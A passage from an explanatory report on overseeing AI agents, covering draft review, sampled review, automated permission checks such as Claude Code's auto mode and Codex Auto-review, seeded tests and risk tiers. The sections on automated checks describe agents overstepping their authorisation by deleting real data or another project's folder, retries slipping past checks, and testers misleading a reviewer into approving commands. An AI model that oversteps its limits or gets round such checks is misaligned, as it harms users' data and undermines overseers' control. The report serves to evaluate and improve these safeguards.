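Changes also queued for review. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of changes with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The same figure for all merged changes peaked near 66 hours and then fell, mainly because fewer changes received a commented review. Late in the study, the company also began letting software approve some changes.

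He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more human comments. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, while Gao and colleagues compared simple averages across projects where AI-assisted work may have been easier. He and colleagues' figures are therefore better evidence of how people review similar changes, but they come from a single company with an unlimited budget for AI tools.

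### What flat revert rates show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused a problem. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes at He's company, though they should have become more common if reviewers had begun to let much worse code through. In the week after an AI-written change, its author opened more bug fixes in the same part of the code than after other changes, but new features increased by nearly the same amount. This suggests that authors were busier rather than repairing faulty work.

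The result is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about whether reviewers still catch the problems they used to. People revert a change only after noticing a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. Teams also fix many faults with a further edit, which doesn't count as a revert, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. The company may also have given AI the safer changes.

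The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays steady. If 2 of 100 changes fail, and later 4 of 200, the rate is still 2% but customers experience twice as many failures. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all changes rose 1.8 times.

Damage that builds up slowly would not show up in reverts. He and colleagues cite research that found growing complexity in projects that adopted an AI coding tool. They also cite a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble maintaining code written with AI than code written without it. It is therefore still unclear how much long-term harm lighter review causes.

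### Which work suits a draft

Draft-only output works well when a competent person can see the likely mistakes by reading the draft, but badly when checking it means doing the task again.

| Draft | What reading it reveals | How well a draft works |
|---|---|---|
| Reply about a late parcel | Tone, promises and, with the order on screen, the date | Well |
| New wording for a help page | Nearly every mistake | Well |
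| Reply about a new symptom | Wrong statements, but not a missing question | Only if the clinician first decides what to ask |
| Summary of 200 complaints | Whether it is clear, but not whether it is accurate | Badly, unless each claim links to its complaints |
| Large change to pricing code | Obvious faults | Badly without tests |

Drafts also have to save time. Let w be the time it takes to write a reply, r the time it takes to check a draft, and q the share of drafts that the reviewer throws away. Drafting saves time only if:

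r < (1 − q) × w

In New York, clinicians saved 20 seconds per reply, or 6.76%, so a reply took about five minutes. They used about one draft in five. To save time at that rate, they would have to judge each draft in under a minute, or less if the drafts they used needed editing. If the retailer's employees discard only one draft in ten and a reply also takes them five minutes, they can spend up to four and a half minutes checking each draft before the drafts stop saving time.

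An organisation may still want drafts that save no time, because they improve the replies or make the work less tiring. But if reviewers throw away most drafts of one kind, the system should stop producing that kind. It should also skip messages that need no answer.

The number of drafts matters as much as their quality. If the retailer's assistant produces 40 replies a day and the employee can read only 25 properly, the backlog grows by 15 a day. The employee will either keep customers waiting or stop reading carefully, as may have happened with some of the silent approvals at He's company. The retailer should cap the number of drafts at what its staff can read properly.

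### What to show with a draft

The reviewer needs to see the evidence next to the draft. For the late parcel, this means showing the customer's message, the order and the courier's latest update, and linking the delivery date in the draft to the record it came from. The software should copy dates, amounts and names directly from the record, because a model can misstate its source.

If the draft revises an existing text, the reviewer should see what changed, because a single altered price is easy to miss on an otherwise familiar page. Short drafts also help. Today's Hospitalist reports that doctors find it easier to make small edits to a shorter message.

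The assistant should also list what it couldn't confirm and what it left out. For example, it might write, "The courier has not updated this parcel since Monday. The customer also asked about a discount, and this reply does not answer that." The list is useful when it includes a problem, but an empty list is weak evidence that the draft is correct, since a model can miss its own mistakes.

A fixed checklist is probably more reliable for catching omissions. Seegmiller and colleagues sorted the content of clinicians' replies into eight themes, including questions about symptoms, questions about medication and what to do if things get worse. A clinic could show these themes next to each draft and mark any that the draft doesn't cover. Where a mistake would be serious, the clinician could write down the main points the reply should make before opening the draft.

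Labelling a draft as "written by AI" is not enough to ensure a thorough review. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall, regardless of their stated intentions.

### Releasing drafts on sampled review

Some drafts become so routine that reading every one wastes time. Suppose five of the retailer's twelve daily replies only tell customers where their parcels are. The retailer could let the assistant send four of them directly and hold one, chosen at random, for an employee to check.

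The retailer should let the automation send only a narrow type of message without review, where mistakes are easy to correct. Answers to complaints, for example, should remain drafts. Burdick doesn't expect that a portal will ever be able to answer patients without a clinician, and a quick check of a sample could miss a reply that omits a crucial question.

If employees send every parcel reply unchanged for a month, that isn't sufficient evidence that the drafts are accurate, because the employees may have stopped reading them. Before the retailer lets the system send replies without review, someone should compare a batch of drafts with the order and courier records, and record factual corrections separately from changes of wording. The batch size depends on the error rate the retailer wants to rule out.

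Software should choose the sample, so that neither the assistant nor a hurried employee can pick the easy cases. Sampling is slow to find rare faults. With a sample of one reply a day, a fault that affects every reply would appear on the first day, but one that affects 1 reply in 50 would take about 50 working days to appear. By then the assistant would have sent about four faulty replies.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which code changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The retailer can do the same by writing down which replies can be sent without review and what would bring review back. One wrong delivery date might call for checking a larger sample of replies, while a reply that reveals another customer's address should send every parcel reply back to the drafts folder until someone finds the cause.

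## Replacing routine approvals with automated checks

By the time sampling finds a faulty reply, the assistant may have sent others like it. An automated check examines each action before it runs, and can do so hundreds of times a day without fatigue. It is a middle ground between asking a person about every action and asking about none, since a person decides only when the check can't or when a rule requires it.

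An automated check can also be worth its cost where human review isn't. On the retailer's American site, reviewing a note edit costs $1 and prevents an average loss of $0.05. If an automated check cost $0.01 and caught 80% of bad edits, it would prevent $0.08 of loss per edit (0.02 × 0.8 × $5). It is harder to establish whether real checks are that good, and most of the published evidence comes from programming tools.

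### One command in Claude Code's auto mode

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix the retailer's order page and "clear out the old test orders". It reads the code and edits three files. Neither step needs a check, because reading is on a fixed safe list and the edits stay inside the project. Claude Code then proposes a command that would delete every order older than 90 days from the database.

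The user's and the company's own rules apply before the automated check. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, a rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. While it is on, auto mode suspends permissions broad enough to let almost any command run. Otherwise, the standing permissions that nearly half of active users had written would let many commands skip the check.

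No rule covers the deletion, so it goes to the two-stage check. The fast filter flags the command, and the slower second stage reasons through the same material. The developer mentioned test orders, but the command would also delete real ones, so the second stage blocks it.

In the March 2026 design, both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't use them to sway the check toward a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. The check therefore can't determine whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

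When the check blocks a command, Claude Code receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. It might list the test orders and delete only those, and the check examines that command too. The developer may never see a prompt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a person decides. It resumes once they approve the action.

Most false alarms therefore lead to one retry instead of an interruption. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions to trigger twenty false alarms. In practice, however, false alarms probably cluster. According to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the check lacks information about the company's systems.

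Retries also give a harmful action more than one chance to get past the check. If the check missed 17% of attempts independently and the agent tried three versions of the same deletion, at least one would get through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). That estimate is pessimistic, because a blocked agent usually changes course and similar attempts tend to get similar decisions, but the limit on consecutive blocks is still important. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the agent keeps working without running the blocked action, so people may not notice the problem until they read the results.

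### What the error rates mean

In Anthropic's March 2026 figures, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses of real overreach from 6.6% to 17%. If an agent took 10,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones, the filter alone would catch about nine of the harmful actions, and both stages together would catch about eight. The second stage would remove 810 needless blocks and add roughly one miss. Even with both stages, 40 of the 48 blocks would be mistakes, which would be tiresome if each one went to a person.

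The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% range is about 9% to 30%, and the check might catch anywhere from seven to nine of the ten. Anthropic also drew the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. If the check misses subtle cases more often, its true miss rate is higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A similar check on the retailer's assistant would probably have trouble with a request such as "sort out this customer's order", which could mean a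 refund, a replacement or an apology.

Users can help the check by naming the action and its target. They can also state a limit, such as "don't deploy until I've looked", and the check will block actions that break it. But the limit disappears if the software drops that message when it shortens the conversation, which is how Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait. For users who need a guarantee, the documentation recommends a rule that forbids the action.

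These rates describe an earlier version of the check. Anthropic has since changed the default model behind it from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and added rules, including one against irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session began. In August, Anthropic reported that the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment with paid testers. Those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks like ordinary work.

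Figures from customers are harder to interpret. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, the payroll software company Gusto reports that roughly 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block. False alarms alone could produce this figure, which the article presents as evidence that the check is effective. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block.

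### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. A fully reversible change on the user's own computer scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company scored 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

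The rates of 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode are for unrequested harm that scored 7 or more. Anthropic found that auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

Users chose their own mode, which may skew the comparison. Anthropic advises people to review changes to live systems themselves, and some of its customers do. If many users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more of the work that can score 7 or higher, regardless of which mode is safer. Matching sessions by what the agent could access would make the comparison fairer.

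The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose 10,000 sessions ran in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual ones and 300 automatic ones. About 6.3 manual sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, compared with 7.2 automatic ones. Auto mode is no longer safer per session if its sessions are more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. That's possible, because they may run longer, but longer sessions also get more done, so harm per finished task might still be lower. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates needed to check this.

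The model's grades may also favour auto mode by excluding some harm that they would count in a manual session. When auto mode blocks an action, the user can get it to go ahead by naming it in a message, and any harm it then causes looks explicitly requested. Under manual approval, the user just clicks "allow", which leaves no such message. The size of this effect is unknown and may be small.

The comparison is still useful because it comes from people's own projects. It is some evidence that auto mode isn't much worse than ordinary manual approval, but it can't show that switching modes would cut serious harm by more than half.

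### Harm that isn't visible in the command

Independent evidence is less favourable. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 programming tasks where the obvious approach causes harm, such as deleting data or leaking a password. It also introduced 102 tasks where the harm is hidden inside a tool the user asks the agent to run. The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what changed, and has a model judge those changes before the command takes effect in the real project.

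| | Harm in the 682 tasks | Completed safely | Harm in the 102 hidden cases | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Caper, inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% |

A command's wording doesn't always reveal its effect. In one example from the paper, the same command to clean and rebuild a project deletes temporary files when run in one folder, but deletes the source code and its history when run in another, because a file that the command uses is different. A check that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

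The absolute figures are a poor guide to how auto mode performs as Anthropic sells it. The researchers used another company's model as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the check, and they ran each task only once. Their runs without approval also used a different agent program, which could account for some of the difference between the first two rows. The comparison between auto mode and Caper is more reliable because both used the same models inside Claude Code, although the researchers designed both Caper and the hidden-harm test.

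Caper can undo a trial run only if the effects stay inside the isolated copy, so the retailer can't use it to rehearse issuing a real refund or sending an email. It would suit a bulk price change better, since software could apply the change to a copy of the catalogue and block it if any price fell by more than half.

Outside testers have also attacked auto mode deliberately, and Anthropic reports that it stopped most but not all of their attempts.

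### Codex Auto-review and Nuro's version

OpenAI takes a different route in Codex, its programming assistant. Codex works inside a sandbox, and most actions there need no review. When it wants to cross the boundary, for example to reach a website or edit a file elsewhere, a second agent approves or refuses the request in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

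| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the second agent, which approved them | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, a person would have answered all 720 requests. With Auto-review, only three reached the user, a 240-fold reduction that is close to OpenAI's general figure of about 200. Most of the work needed no approval under either system because it stayed within the sandbox. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, therefore advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

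The reviewing agent receives more than Claude Code's check does, including tool results and the assistant's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. This extra information may help it judge whether a job number is real, but some of the text could mislead it. Anthropic found that adding this kind of material made its check worse at spotting overreach. OpenAI doesn't report the same comparison, so it isn't clear which design is better.

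In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The 90.3% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 83%, which comes from real cases. Some of the refusals in the other 0.9% may have been correct rather than false alarms, because users approve some requests without examining them.

Codex interrupts the work after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one refused action for a single retry, which the reviewer checks again and may still refuse. OpenAI says the feature doesn't guarantee security. It reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it can't catch harmful actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers have misled it into approving commands, and that it isn't meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

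Before auto mode was available, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, wrote a program that sent each proposed action to a small AI model. The model approved the routine 90% of actions, and the program sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack. This system was closer to risk tiers than auto mode, which normally returns a blocked action to the agent and calls a person only after repeated blocks.

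If one action in ten reached a person, the retailer's assistant would send ten approval requests a day, close to the eight under its risk tiers. A programmer whose agent takes 500 actions would still get 50. Zhou shelved his program when auto mode arrived. Vorwerck gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate for auto mode, so nobody outside Nuro can say whether it protected the company better than Zhou's program did.

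### From a trial to the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026 as a trial for Team plan customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that it became the default for the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through other cloud providers still had to turn it on themselves at that stage.

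That exception no longer applies. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), in an edition checked on 12 November, lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Manual approval remains the default for unattended runs, programs built with Anthropic's developer kit, and organisations using Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. People who had already chosen another mode can keep it, and administrators can switch auto mode off.

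On 22 October, Anthropic also announced that, from the following week, auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This extends the check well beyond programmers, but the safety figures in Anthropic's August article all come from Claude Code. An office assistant may make other kinds of mistakes, such as sending the right document to the wrong client, and the published rates don't show how often the check would catch such mistakes.

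### Should a check replace the person?

Anthropic defends the default by comparing the automated check with how people usually behave. Users approve 97% of prompts, testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did, and many users had already loosened or switched off their controls. For someone working without prompts, even an imperfect check is an improvement. The company also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more code changes, though early adopters may be the most productive users anyway.

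Willison accepts that constant approval is unsafe, but he worries about what the check still misses. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a harmful software package whose use looks routine, and the hidden cases in Wu, Chen and colleagues' test partly support him. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause serious harm. The two approaches are compatible, since a sandbox limits the damage when a check fails. They conflict only if a company treats the check as a reason to give the agent more access.

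Some users object to handing over the decision. Li and colleagues built Conleash, a system of reusable permissions, and asked the 16 people who had tried it about automated approval. Fourteen would use auto mode only for low-stakes tasks, and one wouldn't use it at all. When auto mode judged an action safe but Conleash would have asked the user, all 16 sided with Conleash. Several said Conleash followed their own rules, while auto mode applied a general model of safety.

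These answers came from people who had just used the researchers' own system, and they could choose the cautious option over the permissive one without giving anything up. People's own rules also aren't necessarily effective, even if they prefer them. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules blocked less overreach than people who approved every action.

The participants did identify a real gap. When Li and colleagues replayed 50 work sessions, auto mode stopped 6 of the 291 actions that went beyond an earlier permission. They point out that it was built to look for dangerous actions rather than actions outside what the user has previously allowed. In one session, auto mode let an agent working on one project delete a folder in another. Anthropic's newer rule on destroying existing files might now stop that deletion, but it probably wouldn't stop a harmless-looking edit in the wrong project.

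Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Customers follow this advice in different ways. Zhou returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the health technology company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

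Zhou and Kunsman have to remember to change modes. That is a weak safeguard when sessions start in auto mode and a task can drift from a test copy to a live system. Magnussen's setting stays in place, and the retailer should similarly set a rule that always requires a prompt for refunds and account changes. A rule that matches the wording of a command can miss other ways of doing the same thing, so the payment system should also refuse any large refund that lacks an employee's approval. An automated check can then handle the note edits and other routine work, where a miss costs a few dollars.

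## Testing the controls and changing them

The retailer chose its controls using estimates of how often the assistant makes mistakes and how many of those mistakes employees catch. Both can change within weeks, so the retailer has to keep measuring them and move actions between risk tiers when the results justify it.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
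| Decision time | Whether reviewers had time to read the request | Experts may be quick, and a slow decision may be a window nobody was looking at |
| Rejection rate | Whether reviewers ever refuse | A good assistant gives them little to refuse |
| Edit rate on drafts | Whether reviewers change anything | Most edits may concern greetings and tone |
| Catch rate on seeded tests | How many known bad actions reviewers stop | The tests may be easier to spot than real mistakes |
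| Queue length | Whether reviewers can keep up | Careless approval also empties a queue |
| Standing permissions | How much runs without approval | One broad permission may matter more than fifty narrow ones |
| Unapproved tool use | Whether people have left the approved system | Company logs miss personal phones, and survey results depend on wording |
| Incidents | Harm that the controls failed to prevent | Serious ones are rare, and better reporting raises the count |

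The distribution of decision times is more useful than the average. If an employee approves half of the refunds in two seconds each and spends a minute on each of the others, the average is 31 seconds, which looks careful.

Comparing two measures often answers questions that a single measure leaves open. For example, if employees decide faster and the catch rate holds steady, they have probably become more skilled. If the catch rate falls as they speed up, they have probably stopped reading.

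Most of these measures lose their value once they become targets. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo to Amazon's software engineers, says the company has sometimes counted AI use, code changes and reviews instead of long-term outcomes, which are slow to appear and hard to isolate. The memo accepts that these counts currently correlate well with the results that matter, but warns that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complex. Similarly, if the retailer told employees to refuse 5% of refunds, they could comply by refusing harmless ones.

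### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a harmless imitation of a bad action, placed among real requests. The retailer might show an approver a $180 refund on an $80 order. If the approver allows it, the software records the decision and cancels the payment.

Suppose employees catch 42 of 60 such tests over three months, a catch rate of 70%. Another 60 tests would probably give a slightly different result, so the retailer should also calculate a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the number caught (k), the number of tests (n) and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

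range = (k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) ÷ (n + z²)

For 42 of 60, this is (43.9 ± 7.2) ÷ 63.8, or about 57% to 80%.

How precise the estimate needs to be depends on the decision. Under the expected-loss rule, having employees approve $200 refunds on the American site pays for itself if they catch more than about half of the bad ones, allowing for good refunds they wrongly refuse. Even the low end of the range is above that, so the retailer can keep the approvals without more testing. Narrowing the range to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 320 tests.

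The results are much too rough to rank employees. If six people share the 60 tests equally, someone who catches 7 of 10 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

An overall rate can also hide a weakness. If the retailer runs 20 tests each of wrong amounts, duplicate payments and refunds on someone else's order, employees might catch 19, 17 and 6. They would still catch 42 of 60 overall, but they would miss 14 of the 20 refunds on someone else's order, so the approval screen probably needs to show the customer's name more clearly.

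Frequent tests can make reviewers look better than they are. At an error rate of 2%, twenty requests a day will include a real mistake about once every two or three days. Adding one test a day makes bad requests more than three times as common, which gives reviewers practice and a reason to stay alert. If the retailer stops testing once the results are good, the catch rate may fall again.

### When approval should count as autonomy

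A low catch rate may mean that no one is really approving the actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) assesses this by looking at reviewers' behaviour instead of the software's settings. The working draft proposes a standard record of what an AI agent may do, with evidence that it stays within those limits.

The draft grades an agent's independence from T0 to T4. These grades are separate from the retailer's risk tiers. At T0, the agent can only read or suggest. At T2, a person approves every material action and can see exactly what it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard. At T4, the agent acts without approval inside limits that software enforces.

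To qualify for T2, an agent needs both an approval prompt and a log showing that reviewers take time over decisions, sometimes edit the proposal and sometimes reject it. If the log shows that reviewers consistently accept proposals by reflex, the agent counts as T3, even though its settings still require approval. Hsu and colleagues would also check the quality of a sample of reviews and run seeded tests.

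If the retailer's employees approve refunds by reflex, the retailer should plan as though the assistant issued them alone. It would then need a lower spending cap or a better approval process. Hsu and colleagues point out that a well-designed T4 agent, with limits and a tested way to stop safely, may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable.

As with approval rates, the hard part is telling reflexive approval from careful approval of a good agent. The draft sets no numerical thresholds and says any would need field testing. It also leaves open whether seeded tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. Until this is known, the retailer could treat refund approval as real only while the low end of the catch-rate range stays above its own break-even point.

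Hsu and colleagues want protections for workers and safeguards against using test results to punish people. These measures also have a practical purpose, because employees who fear the tests may refuse anything unusual, which raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

### How much a clean record proves

Seeded tests measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. To learn how often the assistant makes mistakes, the retailer has to check real actions, and it may find none.

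If the true share of harmful actions is q, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1%, the chance of 300 clean refunds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean run even less likely, so 300 clean cases support an upper bound of about 1% with 95% confidence. There is a simple shortcut:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean cases. At six refunds a day, the retailer would need 50 days to collect the 300 cases for the 1% bound and 500 days to collect 3,000. One bad refund among the 300 would raise the 1% bound to about 1.6%.

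The shortcut is valid only if the cases are independent. Three hundred refunds for the same recalled coffee machine all follow one rule, so they are closer to one case than to 300. The checker must also be able to recognise a bad refund. If checkers notice only 70% of bad refunds, 300 clean checks count as only about 210, and the bound rises to 1.4%.

A clean record also goes out of date, because it only shows how the system performed under past conditions. A new model may make different mistakes. A new task, such as calculating partial refunds for damaged furniture, may require judgements that the old cases didn't. The data can also change while the model and task stay the same, for example when a courier rewrites its tracking messages or thieves learn which excuses work.

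In one example from Hsu and colleagues, a bank suspends its assessment of a payments agent when the supplier releases a new model version, and retests the agent. New access, more powerful actions or the loss of an important control would also normally invalidate an assessment, though some smaller changes need only partial retesting. The assessments in their two worked examples, one of a coding agent and one of an agent that examines financial-crime alerts, expire after a month even if nothing changes.

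If cases expire after a month, a retailer that issues six refunds a day would never have more than about 180 current ones. Those support a bound of about 1.7%, so the retailer could not show a rate of 0.1% from live refunds. It could get hundreds of cases in an afternoon by running the new model on old requests with known correct answers, using a test copy of the payment system. But old requests don't contain new kinds of fraud. If a loss would be acceptable only at a rate near 0.1%, the retailer needs a spending cap or continued approval.

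### Moving an action to another tier

An action should move to a lighter tier only if all of these are true:

- since the last change to the model, task or data, enough independent cases have shown that review costs more than it prevents;
- the retailer could accept the largest possible loss before the next check;
- the law doesn't require the heavier control;
- staff have tested the lighter control, for instance by restoring a deleted note.

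Any one of these is enough for a heavier tier:

- a seriously harmful action got past the current control;
- the catch rate on seeded tests fell below the break-even point;
- the assistant gained a model, tool or task that nobody has tested;
- the possible loss grew, perhaps because the retailer started selling more expensive goods.

A heavier tier doesn't have to mean more approvals. If the catch rate fell because employees had too many requests to review, a second approver would double the number of reviews. A lower refund limit would reduce the loss without adding reviews.

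Different people should decide when to tighten a control and when to loosen it. Any employee on duty should be able to pause an action or require approval for it again, because waiting for a meeting could let the harm continue. Only the manager accountable for the losses should be able to approve a lighter control, and only after someone outside the team has checked the evidence, because the team benefits from fewer prompts and may read the evidence too favorably. Whoever handles legal compliance should confirm the minimum control the law requires but doesn't need to decide the rest.

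Every emergency increase in oversight should have an end date. Otherwise each incident adds a check that nobody has a reason to remove. The manager can renew the heavier control, but should have to say what it has caught.

### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

After a serious failure, managers are under pressure to add approvals quickly. News reports in March 2026 said Amazon did so after a series of outages, but the company denies the most widely repeated part of the story.

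The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents on Amazon's shopping website in one week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). In the worst, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, devoted a weekly meeting on 10 March to the problem. The Financial Times reported that he planned to require more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

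Amazon has said publicly that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake have a wider effect than they should have.

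Other reporting suggests that Amazon did tighten its controls. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, under which engineers had to document changes and get two reviews before releasing them. The Financial Times saw two versions of a briefing for the meeting. The first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of the previous year, but someone removed that reference before the meeting.

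These reports may be compatible with Amazon's denial, since a rule for critical systems can apply whether or not the engineer used AI. The evidence for the sign-off rule is the Financial Times' account of internal documents, and Amazon disputes it. Some later coverage, such as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, presents the rule as in force and doesn't mention the denial.

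The reports don't give outage rates from before and after the changes, so they can't show whether tighter review helped. Amazon's public advice since then has been mixed. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued in June that human approval is not necessarily the gold standard because people soon stop paying attention. AWS, the company's cloud business, still recommends requiring approval before code written by AI agents reaches protected branches, along with automated security checks and sandboxed runs.

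The reported rule has several weaknesses, whether or not Amazon adopted it. It sorts changes by the tool used to write them, so a junior engineer would need a senior's approval for an AI-assisted spelling correction but not for a dangerous change written by hand. Engineers could also avoid the delay by not mentioning that they had used AI. The reported 90-day reset is closer to risk tiers because it sorts by the importance of the system. It also has an end date.

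The rule would also have been poorly suited to the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool. A senior engineer could have stopped it only by recognising that the advice came from an outdated wiki page. Either correcting the wiki or limiting how far one engineer's mistake can spread would have worked even if nobody had noticed the error at the time.

Senior engineers' time is the other constraint. If ten junior engineers each make ten AI-assisted changes a week and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 25 hours a week. A senior engineer who spends less time on each review still gets the blame for a failure. The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, which also cites the reported rule, applies Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to people in this position.

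### External approval in DORA's surveys

Research from before AI agents gives some reason to doubt that approval from outside a team prevents failures. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now part of Google, surveys people who build and run software. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim compared teams that needed outside approval for every change to live systems, needed it only for high-risk changes, relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process.

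Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released changes less often and took longer to deliver them and to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams'. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better overall. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with performance.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* report also found that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that this approval was linked to lower failure rates.

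These survey results don't prove that outside approval is useless. Respondents volunteered and estimated their own organisations' delivery speed and failure rates. An organisation with fragile systems may add approvals because its changes keep failing. In that case, approvals could prevent some failures even if the organisation's failure rate is only average. The failure rate also counts a five-minute fault and a six-hour outage equally, so it wouldn't show a benefit limited to the worst incidents.

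Amazon's reported rule also differs from the approval boards in DORA's surveys, because a senior engineer on the same team may know the code well, which would make the rule closer to peer review. The surveys fit the retailer's approach of reserving approval for high-risk actions, but only in that teams working that way were no slower. They are much better evidence that outside approval of every change is slow.

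### Responding to a workaround

An employee going around a control is sometimes a sign that the control needs changing. Suppose the retailer discovers that someone has been pasting customers' complaints into a personal chatbot to write a weekly summary.

To contain any harm, the retailer first stops the sharing, finds out which complaints the employee pasted, deletes them from the chatbot if possible and replaces any password they contained. If personal data has reached a company that shouldn't have it, the GDPR may require the retailer to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach. That deadline is a good reason not to begin with a disciplinary hearing, since the employee may stop talking about what happened.

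Next, someone asks what the employee was trying to do and which control was in the way. Here, the approved assistant can open only one order at a time, so it can't summarise 200 complaints. The answer determines which of three responses fits:

- **Remove the burden** if the control prevents little harm. An employee who switched off all prompts because of constant requests to approve order look-ups needs look-ups to run freely, with the refund prompts back on.
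- **Supply an approved route** if the task is legitimate but the method is risky. The complaints need a summary tool that removes names and addresses first and keeps the text within the retailer's systems.
- **Enforce the rule** if the control prevents serious harm and a workable route already exists. An employee who gave the assistant standing permission for large refunds to save a few minutes should lose the ability to change that setting.

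When the retailer discovers one case, other people are usually doing the same thing. It should look for the same pattern elsewhere, then check a month later whether it has stopped. If employees still use the personal chatbot after getting the new tool, the tool may be too slow or may not do what they need.

### Bans, amnesties and approved alternatives

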